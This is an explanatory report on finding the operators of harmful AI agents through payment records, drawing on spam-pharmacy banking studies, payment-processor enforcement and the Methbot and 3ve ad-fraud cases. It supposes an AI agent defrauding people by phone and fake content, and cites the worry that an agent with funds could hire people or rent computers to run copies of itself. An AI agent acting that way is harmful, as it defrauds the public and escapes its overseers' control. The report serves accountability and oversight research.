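# Following the Money to Identify the People Behind Harmful AI Agents

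## What payment records can reveal about an agent's operator

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a telephone line, to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human approval of each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its task. When an agent cheats or harasses someone, the victim usually encounters a website, a message or a voice on the phone, with nothing that names the operator. But agents cost money to run, and some bring money in. Companies keep records of those payments, and investigators have long used such records to find the people behind ordinary fraud. How well this method works for agents depends on which payments exist, who keeps the records, and who has the legal power to read them.

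### The payments around one agent

In an invented case, an operator sets an agent to sell a worthless supplement for joint pain. The agent fills a few dozen websites with health articles that carry advertising, and it phones people who leave their numbers there. It also uploads machine-made relaxation music to streaming services under the same brand. Some of the people it calls agree to pay by bank transfer for a treatment plan that does not exist. The agent uses a language model from a model provider, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers and sells access to it. Each request to the model carries an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer account to charge.

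The money moves over payment rails, such as card networks, bank transfers and blockchains. To take cards, the supplement shop needs a merchant account with an acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on the shop's behalf. The advertising and music platforms treat the operator as a payee who is owed a share of revenue. Each supplier keeps a billing record with the name the customer gave, the payment method, the charges, and the times and logs of use.

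| Payment | Who holds the record | What it usually contains | How others can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent: model access | Model provider | Name and email given at sign-up, payment method, charges, logs of prompts and outputs | Prosecutor: subpoena for account data, warrant for content. Victim: civil subpoena |
| Spent: servers | Hosting company | Customer name, payment method, login times, network addresses | As for model access |
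| Spent: domain names | Registrar | Contact details, payment method, renewal dates | Subpoena; some registrars also answer direct requests from people with a legal claim |
| Spent: phone numbers | Telephone carrier | Subscriber's name and address, call records, payment records | Subpoena |
| Earned: advertising | Advertising network | Payee's name, bank account, tax details, earnings per site | The network reads its own files; everyone else needs a subpoena |
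| Earned: royalties | Music distributor | Payee's name, bank account, plays per track | The distributor reads its own files; everyone else needs a subpoena |
| Earned: sales | Acquiring bank and payment processor | Owner's identity, business address, payout account, sales and refunds | The buyer's bank sees which merchant charged the card; the rest takes a subpoena |
| Earned: fraud by bank transfer | The recipient's bank | Account holder's name, where the money went next | The victim reports to their own bank; a prosecutor subpoenas the recipient's |

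Records of earnings tend to lead closer to an agent's operator than records of spending. An operator can pay for a server with someone else's card, even a stolen one, and the server will run until the charge fails. Earnings, however, have to end up somewhere the operator can spend them. A borrowed bank account or a company with a hired director can still hide who the operator is.

A payment record is also more useful than a sign-up form because it often leads to a bank. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks and some other financial firms to establish who a customer is before serving them, and to monitor what they do afterwards. Model providers mostly rely on what the customer types in. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists name, email address and phone number at sign-up, plus payment information from customers who buy something. Since July 2026 the company can also ask for a government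 identity document and a selfie, but only from a small group whose accounts it has flagged, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

### Who can obtain the records

Prosecutors can get payment records most easily because they can use legal process, meaning the subpoenas, warrants and court orders that compel a company to hand over records. In the United States, the rules for communication and computing services are in section 2703 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. A provider that receives a subpoena must disclose a customer's name, address, connection records or session times, length and type of service, subscriber number or temporary network address, and "means and source of payment", including any card or bank account number. Congress added the payment details,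 session times and network addresses in 2001. The earlier list had little beyond name, address, subscriber number and telephone billing. Federal law doesn't require a judge to approve the subpoena, as the telephone company Verizon explains to its customers.

What the customer wrote and received is harder to get than account data. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) follows the same division, requiring a subpoena for account data and a warrant for prompts and answers. Investigators can therefore get the card number of an agent's operator with a subpoena, but they need a warrant for the instructions that would show what the operator intended.

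According to the *Quick Reference Guide*, an extract from the US Justice Department's manual on searches, even a provider that notices something wrong may not volunteer billing data to the government if it serves the public, unless a statutory exception applies. OpenAI makes emergency disclosures where it believes someone faces death or serious injury, and a supplement fraud would hardly qualify. OpenAI also warns that it may not keep records unless the government asks it to preserve them. Such a request obliges a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and a renewed request adds another 90.

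Requests for user data are more complicated when they cross borders. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company. Police outside Ireland who want those users' data generally have to use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain evidence under the second government's law. OpenAI's US company sometimes answers foreign orders directly, and otherwise tells the requester to use mutual legal assistance too.

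The victim of the supplement fraud would have a much harder time getting these records. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil requests for user data only from two courts in California, or from elsewhere once a California court has adopted them. The request should identify the account, for instance by email address, and OpenAI warns that names, network addresses, physical addresses or phone numbers alone may not be enough to find it. The victim has little more than a phone number and a web address. Where the law allows, OpenAI also notifies the user before disclosing data, which gives a fraudulent operator time to move.

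An advertising network or music distributor can check its own payee records without a court order and stop the next payment the same day. But like any other private party, it needs a subpoena to get the operator's account records from the model provider.

Governments increasingly request account data from AI companies. OpenAI received 57 requests for account data without content in the second half of 2024, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for that period, and 620 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. These requests do not always succeed. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in 146 of 224 cases, covering 307 accounts, according to its report for that period. Anthropic provided data in 7 of 20 cases over the same half-year. These totals cover investigations of every kind, so they don't show how many concerned agents.

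### From the act to a person

These records can lead to the operator only if investigators can link the harmful act to an account, the account to a payment method, the payment method to a verified name, and the name to a person a court can reach.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim sees only the agent's act, while the model provider sees only the account behind it. They call linking the two "agent attribution" and have tested a technical method for it. They concede that investigators can already do this in individual cases by combining platform records, server logs, financial trails and legal process. But they object that each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can produce incidents faster than investigators can work through them. If the operator runs the model on their own machines, there is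 no model provider's account to find, and investigators have to start from the phone line, the domain or the sales.

Even if an investigator finds the account, its payment records may not identify the operator. If the operator used a stolen card or someone else's API key, the billing record leads to another victim. A prepaid card may have no verified name behind it, and a company account may be in the name of a director who was paid to sign papers. Even a correct name can be useless, because the humans behind agents may be "out of jurisdiction, dead, judgment-proof, or difficult to locate", as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs*. Judgment-proof people are too poor, or too careful with their assets, for a court award against them to be worth anything, which is more of a barrier to compensation than to prosecution.

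Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links holds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then holds about 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If any one link can never hold, the chain fails however good the other records are. But the operator of our invented agent has left eight kinds of payment behind, and the investigator needs only one that leads to the operator. A second trail with the same odds raises the chance of success to about 61 percent. The chance would be higher if the trails were wholly separate, but they end at the same person. If that person lives where no court will act, the other six kinds of billing record won't help.

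### Disruption, identification and responsibility

Even a partial chain can be useful. If the acquiring bank closes the merchant account, the supplement shop stops taking cards that day, whether or not anyone learns who owned it. Disruption of this kind makes an activity unprofitable or impossible without necessarily finding the person behind it. Identification requires connecting the act to a named person or organisation, which an account number alone doesn't do. Legal responsibility also requires a court or regulator to hold that person or organisation liable or guilty.

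These results do not always occur together, as the fake robocalls of January 2024 show, although no agent was involved. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which an AI-generated copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, had made the recording with a voice generator from the company ElevenLabs. Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls* reports that Carpenter says he was hired by the political consultant Steve Kramer, was paid through the payment app Venmo, and believed Biden's campaign had authorised the work. ElevenLabs later closed Carpenter's account, but this disruption came late and affected Carpenter rather than Kramer. Because Carpenter was the company's customer, its billing record could have identified only him, whereas the Venmo payment connects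 him to Kramer.

The FCC (2024), the US telephone regulator, described how the calls passed from Kramer through two intermediary firms to a carrier, Lingo Telecom. Lingo settled for $1 million and, as Telecompetitor reported, agreed to check each customer's identity and line of business against independent records. The FCC (2024) fined Kramer $6 million after finding that he had knowingly caused thousands of illegal calls with intent to defraud and cause harm. Kramer admitted to creating the calls, so identification was not in dispute, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him on all criminal charges in June 2025, according to WSHU's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

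An agent's operator can also argue that they never told it to do what it did. California limits part of this defence. Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. When an agent improvises, the main dispute is likely to be over foreseeability.

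Bailey (2026) described an older version of the problem in English law in *Growth and regulation*, a speech he gave as governor of the Bank of England. A principal is normally responsible for an agent who stays within the assigned task, but an agent who goes beyond it becomes personally responsible. This rule assumes that the agent has legal standing, as a human or a company does. Bailey asked whether the principal is responsible at all times if the agent is software, but said that this was not a question for the Bank to answer.

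### Finance as a means of controlling agents

A member of the Bank's staff had already proposed a larger role for the payment system. In 2025 Peter Denton, who works in its Payments Operations Division, published *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* on Bank Underground, a blog where staff give their own views, which are not necessarily the Bank's. The essay's argument begins with the advanced chips used to train AI models. Governments find these chips convenient to regulate because they can count them, detect them and deny them to people, and because few firms make them. Chip controls do less once a model is trained, and much of what the model can then do depends on the tools it can use. Money is one of the most powerful of these tools, since an agent with funds can hire people, buy advertising or rent computers to run copies of itself.

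Finance, in Denton's account, has the same four properties as chips. It is quantifiable, because every payment has an amount. It is concentrated, because most payments cross a few banks, card networks and messaging systems. That makes it detectable, since those firms can see the payments, and excludable, since they can refuse them. Governments already rely on this for money laundering and sanctions, where enforcement is imperfect and still imposes enough friction to matter. Denton floats five measures for agents:

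- mandatory registration of wallets that agents control;
- tighter management of the software connections through which agents reach financial services;
- limits on what such a wallet may pay for, or on the number and value of its payments;
- flagging of unusual payments by agents, with a procedure for escalating them;
- powers, set up in advance, to cut agents off in high-risk situations.

He sees this as granting agents a capability that the authorities can take back, and the rules can be relaxed if the fears prove overstated. He argues that agents that pay in crypto would still mostly have to go through the services that exchange it for ordinary money.

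Nearly all of these measures count as disruption under the distinctions above. Spending limits and cut-off powers stop an agent regardless of who owns it. Only registration directly concerns identification, and Denton does not specify whose name the register would hold or who would check it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for agents that trade and pay, is more specific. It recommends that the operator pass a KYC check when deploying the agent, because existing KYC rules assume a human account holder. The check would tie the operator's legal identity to the agent's digital identifier. Denton also asks who is responsible when an agent goes wrong and lists the available legal theories, but his main concern is keeping control of agents rather than finding their operators.

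His measures also apply to agents that hold money themselves, but the supplement agent doesn't need to hold any. Its operator can pay for the model, the servers and the phone line with an ordinary card and collect the takings in an ordinary bank account, without giving the agent a wallet. This arrangement, in which the agent does the work and a person handles the money, is hard to reconcile with Denton's claim that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale". Investigators are left with the operator's own accounts, to which banks already apply KYC rules.

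## Spam pharmacies and the few banks that served them

The closest measurements of how much a hidden business depends on ordinary bank accounts come from research on email spam. Around 2010, spammers sent tens of billions of messages a day, many of them advertising pills, fake watches and pirated software. They sent much of this spam through botnets, which are networks of hacked computers under remote control. The trade didn't involve AI agents, but it resembled the hypothetical supplement fraud in that software did the visible work, the people behind it stayed out of sight, and customers paid by card.

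### How the business worked

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) describes most spammers in this trade as affiliates, who steered customers to someone else's online shop and earned a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of the sale. An affiliate program handled everything else, including supplying shop templates and shopping carts, paying the affiliates, arranging for suppliers to ship the goods, and finding banks that would process the card payments. One program could run a great many shops. EvaPharmacy, for example, used more than 11,000 domain names.

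A single order could involve half a dozen countries. On 27 October 2010 a botnet called Grum sent a Viagra advertisement that linked to a shop named Pharmacy Express. Someone had registered the shop's domain nine days earlier through a Russian registrar. The server that translated the domain into a network address was in China, the shop's pages came from a machine in Brazil, and the payment page came from one in Turkey. The buyer's money went to Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan. Ten days later the goods arrived from Chennai, India. Pharmacy Express belonged to a program called Mailien, based in Russia.

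Customers usually got what they had ordered. When Levchenko and colleagues bought from such shops, sellers took the money for 56 orders and delivered 49. Sellers had good reason to deliver, because a cheated buyer can ask their bank to reverse the payment (a chargeback), and a seller with too many chargebacks can lose its merchant account.

### What an undercover purchase reveals

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that a card payment involves five parties: the cardholder, the issuing bank that supplied the card, the card network (such as Visa), the acquiring bank and the merchant. When the buyer enters a card number, the merchant passes it to its acquiring bank, which asks the issuing bank through the network to approve the payment. The issuing bank can see a number that identifies the acquiring bank, the country where that bank operates, an identifier for the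 merchant account, and a code for the type of goods. It also receives the short text that will appear on the buyer's statement.

A shop can hide its servers behind hacked computers, but the bank that issued the customer's card must know the shop's acquiring bank in order to send it the money. An ordinary customer sees only the text on the statement, so Levchenko and colleagues arranged with a card issuer to see the whole record. They used a new prepaid Visa card for every order and bought only herbal and over-the-counter products, replicas, and software their university already had a licence for. They paid no program more than $277.

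To choose which shops to buy from, the researchers first collected nearly a billion web addresses advertised in spam between August and October 2010. Some came from anti-spam companies and others from bot software that the researchers ran in a controlled environment. They visited sites covering 98 percent of the addresses, grouped pages with similar content, and used handwritten rules to match the groups to programs. They identified 45 programs, which used 69,002 domains in total. Of these programs, 30 sold pharmaceuticals, ten sold replicas and five sold software.

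Levchenko and colleagues attempted 120 purchases. In 76 cases the seller's bank asked for and received approval, and those 76 purchases involved only 13 sellers' banks. To estimate how much each bank mattered, the researchers assumed that each program used one bank for all its shops, which their repeat purchases mostly confirmed, and weighted each program by its share of the spam. By this measure, three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, served over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods, and Azerigazbank alone served over 60 percent. These figures are weighted by spam volume rather than sales, so they overstate the importance of programs that advertised heavily but sold little.

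The purchases also connected shops to the programs behind them. Seemingly independent brands shared a bank, an order-number format and the wording of their emails. Some programs said that they forbade spam and that spammers must have stolen their shop templates. The researchers therefore bought from sites that two of the largest programs, GlavMed and RX-Promotion, promoted on their own support forums. Those orders went through the same banks as orders from the spam-advertised copies, which makes the claim of stolen templates hard to believe. An investigator could now link spam to an organisation, but not yet to a named person.

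### Why banks were harder to replace than servers

Domain registration was also concentrated, with one Russian registrar, NauNet, having sold almost 40 percent of the spam-advertised domains. But spammers who lost domains could buy replacements in bulk for under a dollar each, and had about 900 accredited registrars to choose from. Web hosting companies that ignored complaints charged as little as $30 a month. Neither registration nor hosting was much of a chokepoint, meaning a service that many wrongdoers need and few companies supply.

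Merchant accounts were harder to get. Only Visa and Mastercard reached most Western customers, and few of the thousands of banks on their networks would knowingly serve these sellers, whom the industry calls "high-risk". Opening an account directly with a bank involved checks by several companies and took days or weeks. Some intermediaries offered sellers the use of an existing account, but Levchenko and colleagues found none that would do this in less than five days.

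Losing an account was also expensive. The acquiring bank has to cover chargebacks if a merchant disappears, so it charges risky merchants more and holds back part of their revenue. According to McCoy and colleagues, an ordinary shop might pay under 2 percent of its revenue in fees, while a high-risk seller could pay 10 percent or more. The bank would commonly hold back another 10 percent for 90 to 180 days. A seller whose account closed would probably lose that money, which in many cases was more than $1 million.

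Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for four months after their main study. Around 25 January 2011, several large programs moved from Azerigazbank to Bank Standard, also in Azerbaijan. It was the only new bank to appear in that time. The other programs kept their banks or moved to others already on the list.

The same bottleneck would apply to a shop run by an AI agent. The agent can make domains, web pages and advertising even cheaper to replace than they were in 2010, but it would still have to wait just as long for a bank to finish its checks.

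Levchenko and colleagues proposed using this delay against the sellers. American issuing banks could refuse certain types of online payment to blacklisted acquiring banks, and a modest number of undercover purchases would keep the blacklist current. The defenders would then move faster than the sellers, which is rare in fighting spam. The researchers had less hope of persuading the acquiring banks directly, partly because selling such goods was not clearly illegal in the countries where those banks operated.

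### What happened after complaints

Brand owners put pressure on the acquiring banks through the card networks, using a procedure they had agreed on with the payment companies and the White House's coordinator for intellectual property enforcement. A brand owner would place a test order with a suspect shop and send the evidence to the card network. The network would identify the acquiring bank and tell it to deal with the merchant or face fines. In June 2011 Visa also classified online pharmacies as high-risk and increased its fines.

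McCoy and colleagues, including several members of the earlier team, studied the effects. Their data cover 676 attempted orders over more than two years, including the original 76 purchases. The orders were from 40 programs, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling software, and the 429 that succeeded went through 30 banks. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints against the merchant accounts of more than 25 programs. In all but a few cases, the account stopped appearing in their purchases within 30 days of the complaint.

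Closing an account hurts a seller only if a replacement is hard to find. So for every merchant account that went out of use, McCoy and colleagues checked what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same program. The table groups their counts into three outcomes.

| Accounts that went out of use | Next purchase went through the same bank | Next purchase went through a different bank | No later purchase succeeded |
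|---|---|---|---|
| All, no complaint (185) | 67 (36%) | 84 (45%) | 34 (18%) |
| All, after a complaint (48) | 5 (10%) | 33 (69%) | 10 (21%) |
| Pharmacies, no complaint (141) | 49 (35%) | 66 (47%) | 26 (18%) |
| Pharmacies, after a complaint (32) | 3 (9%) | 25 (78%) | 4 (13%) |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 18 (41%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (18%) |
| Software, after a complaint (16) | 2 (13%) | 8 (50%) | 6 (38%) |

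After a complaint, 69 percent of the next purchases went through a different bank, compared with 45 percent without one. Banks that received a complaint apparently tended to drop the customer instead of giving it another account. But most programs found another bank, and purchases failed only slightly more often after a complaint (21 percent) than without one (18 percent). Failures rose only among software sellers, from 18 to 38 percent, and fell among pharmacies from 18 to 13 percent.

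The software result is based on six failures in 16 cases. If two of those six programs had found a bank, the failure rate would have been 25 percent instead of 38 percent. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small tables, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The evidence for the increase in changes of bank is much stronger, since chance would produce such an increase less than one time in a hundred. Both calculations overstate the certainty because they treat each account as a separate case, though some belonged to the same program.

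The comparison isn't an experiment either, because brand owners chose whom to complain about. The researchers didn't learn of every complaint, so some accounts in the "no complaint" rows may have received one. Sellers may have refused some orders only because they recognised the researchers as test buyers. Also, in late November 2011, just as a large software manufacturer was pursuing its complaints, an unrelated banking crisis affected Latvijas Krajbanka, a Latvian bank and one of only four that had been serving the software programs.

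McCoy and colleagues found better evidence about software in what the sellers told one another. In late November 2011, a program called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for a new one. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later, someone posted on a forum that all such programs had closed. This was an exaggeration, since at least two programs kept their banks by removing the complaining manufacturer's products from their shops. They still sold pirated copies of other companies' software, but the manufacturer no longer had grounds to complain.

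The researchers attributed the result to persistence. The manufacturer complained about every software program and then about each new account, until even banks that specialised in risky customers had little reason to accept such an account. Complaints against pharmacy programs were less consistent, and those programs were larger and more profitable. The evidence suggests that relentless complaints can largely shut down a small trade, while occasional ones mostly make sellers change banks.

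### How the sellers adapted

Because every complaint began with a test purchase, sellers tried to keep out test buyers. Some called new customers to confirm orders, or asked for identity documents. Others rejected buyers who resembled earlier investigators, or served only existing customers. These checks also drove away real customers. After one pharmacy program began requiring photo identification, an affiliate reported that only about 10 percent of orders were going through.

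Sellers also began to disguise what they sold. Every card payment carries a merchant category code, which identifies the type of business to the issuing bank. In 2010, Levchenko and colleagues found that 85 percent of pharmacy purchases carried the correct code for drug stores, probably because Visa heavily fined false coding. After Visa's new rules singled out the pharmacy codes for extra scrutiny, false coding became more common. By 2012, McCoy and colleagues found false codes, such as those for cosmetics or groceries, on almost half of the pharmacy payments from the previous eight months and close to 70 percent of the most recent ones. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

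The rules had therefore made the payment data less reliable for finding pharmacies. But a false code also gave the bank a reason to close the account as soon as it found out, without waiting for a brand owner to complain. Some programs tried to replace cards with bank transfers, Western Union, cash on delivery, PayPal or Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues report that this failed for the software sellers.

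The contest continued after 2012, with more specialised firms involved. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes "rogue payment facilitators", companies that process card payments for sellers of counterfeit electronics and luxury goods. They screen out test purchases and share blacklists of suspected investigators. By then, such services had become essential to the sellers' profits. This suggests that complaints still hurt sellers, but that sellers could pay someone to deal with them.

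### How some owners came to be named

The researchers did not identify anyone from these purchases. They had no power to demand the acquiring banks' files, and most of the banks were in places such as Azerbaijan, Latvia and Mauritius. The files might not have named the sellers anyway, because several programs appear to have shared accounts that belonged to a payment intermediary, and a seller could also apply through a shell company, one that exists only on paper. Levchenko and colleagues came across an account provider that advertised "ready-made shell companies already incorporated, immediately available". The brand owners did not need names, because they only needed the accounts closed.

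The alleged owners of two of the biggest programs became known because they were feuding. Igor Gusev and Pavel Vrublevsky had co-founded ChronoPay, a Russian payment company. The journalist Brian Krebs reported on his site Krebs on Security (2011) that an anonymous source had given him a stolen copy of GlavMed's database. It listed more than 1.5 million orders from over 800,000 customers between May 2007 and June 2010. The source described Gusev as the program's alleged owner and predicted that he would soon face charges. Krebs on Security later published leaked chats in which Gusev apparently told an associate in August 2010 that Vrublevsky had given the database to the Americans.

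Russian officials announced a criminal investigation of Gusev in late September 2010. SpamIt, the branch of the business that worked with email spammers, closed soon afterwards, and the volume of spam worldwide fell steeply. Krebs thought this was probably because SpamIt's affiliates needed time to move to other programs. The trade publication Securing Industry reported that the charges were said to be the first of their kind in Russia. Gusev said he was innocent and went into hiding.

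Vrublevsky's alleged role came out in much the same way. Hackers had taken tens of thousands of emails from ChronoPay, and copies reached Krebs and Gusev. On his site, Krebs on Security, Krebs concluded from the emails that Vrublevsky co-owned Rx-Promotion and that ChronoPay processed its card payments. Vrublevsky admitted to Krebs that ChronoPay had processed them, but said it had stopped in October 2010. The emails also contained negotiations to buy the GlavMed database for $15,000, though Vrublevsky denied leaking it. Russian police arrested him in 2011, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher suggests bribery behind recent arrest of ChronoPay co-founder*.

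Both men were identified from stolen company records, which no card issuer or test buyer could have seen. The Russian criminal case doesn't independently confirm the identifications. Police also arrested Dmitry Stupin, allegedly GlavMed's other owner, and seized more than four years of his chats, which someone later leaked. In the chats, Krebs on Security found discussions of bribing officials to start or delay investigations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security researcher reveals that pharma spam may no longer be profitable* reports that the chats also contained signs of financial trouble.

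Someone investigating a harmful AI agent can't count on a rival stealing the operator's files. Without those files, the investigator would need a subpoena or other legal order that the bank must obey.

### Action against the processors

Authorities can also take action against companies that process payments for fraudsters. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has repeatedly sued payment processors for this. Its head of consumer protection, Mufarrige (2026), argued in *Prepared Remarks for George Mason University* that a processor that ignores warning signs probably has more than one dishonest customer, so a single case can stop several frauds. He also argued that fraudsters falsify information about merchants because card networks rely on it to detect fraud.

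In 2025 the FTC settled with Paddle, a company that took card payments through its own merchant accounts for many unrelated sellers. The agency alleged that some of those sellers were foreign tech-support fraudsters. Because Paddle's name was on the receipts, defrauded customers often complained to Paddle, which typically replied that it only provided the payment service. The company agreed to pay $5 million, screen its clients more closely, and report regularly on their transactions to its own payment processors.

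When a seller uses an arrangement like Paddle's, the payment record from an undercover purchase leads to the company in the middle, and the investigator has to ask that company who the seller is. Such a company is often easier to reach than a bank in Baku, and it has more to lose.

In a second case, the FTC sued the payment processor Cliq, then called CardFlex, in 2014 for handling payments for a scheme that took more than $275 million from consumers. In January 2026 the agency asked a court to hold the company and its two principals in contempt of the resulting order. It alleges they processed hundreds of millions of dollars for merchants already on the card networks' list of high-risk merchants. If the FTC wins, the payment trail will have led to named people whom the court can hold responsible, although they ran the processor and not the frauds.

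### The same pressure on lawful sellers

Payment companies can cut off lawful sellers just as easily. On 11 July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group against pornography, published an open letter to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and other payment companies. The letter, 404 Media reported, asked them to stop processing payments for gaming platforms that hosted games with themes of rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Four days later Steam, Valve's large online game shop, banned "certain kinds of adult content" and cited restrictions from its payment companies. On 23 July the smaller shop itch.io removed every adult game from its search and browse pages.

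Itch.io hid all adult content without warning the creators, affecting far more than the games in the complaint, and reviewed it afterwards. The company explained in its *Update on NSFW content* (2025) that anyone can publish on the site, that it has over two million product pages, and that it couldn't trust creators' own labels to find the disputed games. Losing PayPal or the processor Stripe would have hurt every seller on the site, and a small company had little ability to "push back". Itch.io began to restore adult games to its listings on 31 July.

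Mastercard denied responsibility in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), writing that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game platforms, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve disagreed, according to PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*. Valve said that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had instead communicated with payment processors and their acquiring banks. Valve told the processors that it tried to sell only games that were legal to distribute. The processors rejected this and cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that are illegal or that, in Mastercard's "sole discretion", may damage its goodwill.

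Both accounts may be accurate. Mastercard's rule, and the penalties behind it, could have made the processors cautious enough that Mastercard never had to look at a game. But a rule about goodwill covers much more than the complaints against the spam shops, which required a test purchase and a brand owner whose rights the seller had infringed. PC Gamer noted that the games were legal in the United States, however objectionable some of them were.

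*Shut Up and Take My Money!* (Beebe, 2022) argues that payment companies have regulated lawful sex work in this way for two decades without answering to voters. PayPal stopped handling adult content in 2003, citing fraud. Adult businesses do have more chargebacks, up to 4 percent of transactions by one industry estimate, compared with less than 1 percent for low-risk businesses. Beebe attributes part of that difference to stigma. Beebe also cites an estimate that up to 250,000 performers lost income when Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for the pornography site Pornhub in December 2020. The site itself switched to cryptocurrency and was large enough to negotiate with specialist processors.

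A payment ban can hurt a lawful seller more than a fraudulent one. The pharmacy programs kept accounts at several banks and disguised their business when they had to. A company like itch.io, which operates under its own name and wants to keep its processors, has to comply at once.

The American government now presses payment companies both not to ignore fraud and not to refuse customers unfairly. Three weeks after Mufarrige's speech about processors that ignore fraud, the FTC's chairman wrote to the heads of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard about customers who had lost financial services because of their political or religious views. In the letter to Visa, which does not mention adult games, the FTC (2026) warned that refusing service unfairly or contrary to the company's own terms may break the same law the agency uses to sue lax processors.

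## Advertising fraud: the Methbot and 3ve prosecutions

American prosecutors pursuing two advertising frauds, Methbot and 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), could use legal process to obtain bank records, unlike the researchers who bought from spam shops. In both frauds, software posed as people looking at web pages, and advertisers paid for the views. Prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed charges against eight men in November 2018. The schemes ran on ordinary automation, not AI agents. However, Aleksandr Zhukov, who led Methbot, claimed to have developed artificial intelligence tools for an "absolutely legal" advertising business, according to The Record's *King of Fraud sentenced to 10 years in prison*.

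### How an advertiser's money reaches a website

Most advertising space on the web is sold by automated auction. The *Indictment* (2018) in the U.S. District Court, Eastern District of New York, describes how the auctions work:

1. Someone opens a web page. The page's owner, or publisher, offers the empty advertising space through a supply-side platform, which runs auctions for publishers.
2. Companies that want to advertise bid through demand-side platforms, which act for buyers.
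3. The auction ends within milliseconds, and the winner's advertisement loads.
4. The demand-side platform pays the supply-side platform with the advertiser's money. The supply-side platform passes the payment towards the publisher, often through one or more advertising networks, and each firm along the way takes a fee.

The buyer sees neither the visitor nor the page. Its software receives a message called a bid request, which gives the page's address, the visitor's network address and details such as the size of the advertising space, and any of this can be false. A fraudster can sell fake visitors to a real publisher, who may believe the visitors are real, or give a blank page the address of a well-known newspaper, which the industry calls domain spoofing. The newspaper earns nothing from the sale, because the money goes to whichever account offered the space.

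Advertisers commonly pay a lump sum, while publishers earn money per view or click. A single fake view costs so little that nobody is likely to notice it. In *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), Google and White Ops, a security firm that sells bot detection, explain that fraudsters take small amounts from many companies so that the losses look unconnected.

### Methbot: rented servers posing as people

Zhukov, a Russian citizen, owned Media Methane, an advertising network with offices in Russia and Bulgaria. Other networks paid it to place their advertisements on publishers' pages. From September 2014, Zhukov and his associates showed the advertisements to machines instead. He rented more than 2,000 servers in Dallas and Amsterdam, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York (*Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*). The servers loaded advertisements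 on blank pages that supposedly belonged to more than 6,000 publishers, including The New York Times.

The servers had to look like computers in American homes. Zhukov leased more than 765,000 network addresses and registered them in the names of major US internet providers. The group's programmers made the servers simulate mouse movements, scroll down the page and appear to be logged in to Facebook. According to the indictment, one member warned that videos had to be "watched for 60-90 seconds", because advertisers often refused to pay for shorter views. An AI agent that operates an ordinary browser could now imitate much of this behaviour without such detailed programming.

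The group recorded its revenue in an online control panel. On one day in October 2016, its servers sent more than 442 million bid requests and loaded more than 16 million advertisements, which brought in over $56,000, or about a third of a cent per advertisement.

White Ops exposed Methbot in December 2016 and estimated its revenue at $3 million to $5 million a day. The Record repeated that estimate in its report on the sentencing. Even the lower figure is more than 50 times what the control panel showed for that October day. The trial judge put the loss at $7.6 million for the whole scheme, which ran for more than two years.

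The judge's figure may be somewhat low. Prosecutors said that Zhukov kept 75 percent of the proceeds and made more than $4.8 million, which implies total proceeds of at least $6.4 million. The judge's figure would then leave only about $1.2 million in fees for all the intermediary platforms and networks. But no plausible correction would bring the total close to $3 million a day. Estimates of how much advertisers now lose to bots often come from companies that sell detection and deserve the same caution.

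### 3ve: hacked home computers

Sergey Ovsyannikov, a citizen of Kazakhstan, had bought fake traffic from the Methbot group and advised its programmers. In December 2015 he launched his own scheme with Aleksandr Isaev, a Russian, and Yevgeniy Timchenko, also from Kazakhstan. They also operated behind an advertising network, which was registered in Edinburgh.

The group used real home computers instead of servers disguised as them. According to the indictment, it had access to more than 1.7 million infected machines at once, including about a million in the United States. Each machine opened a browser window that its owner couldn't see, loaded a fabricated page and offered the advertising space for sale. The pages imitated more than 86,000 domains. The group also checked whether security companies had flagged the infected computers, and vetted more than 9.7 million network addresses in about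 four months.

Prosecutors charged only part of what Google and White Ops call 3ve. The two companies describe three connected operations, with more than 60,000 accounts selling advertising space at their peak. Seller accounts were evidently much easier to get than the merchant accounts that the spam pharmacies depended on. An advertising platform that closed a hundred seller accounts would hardly have hurt the business.

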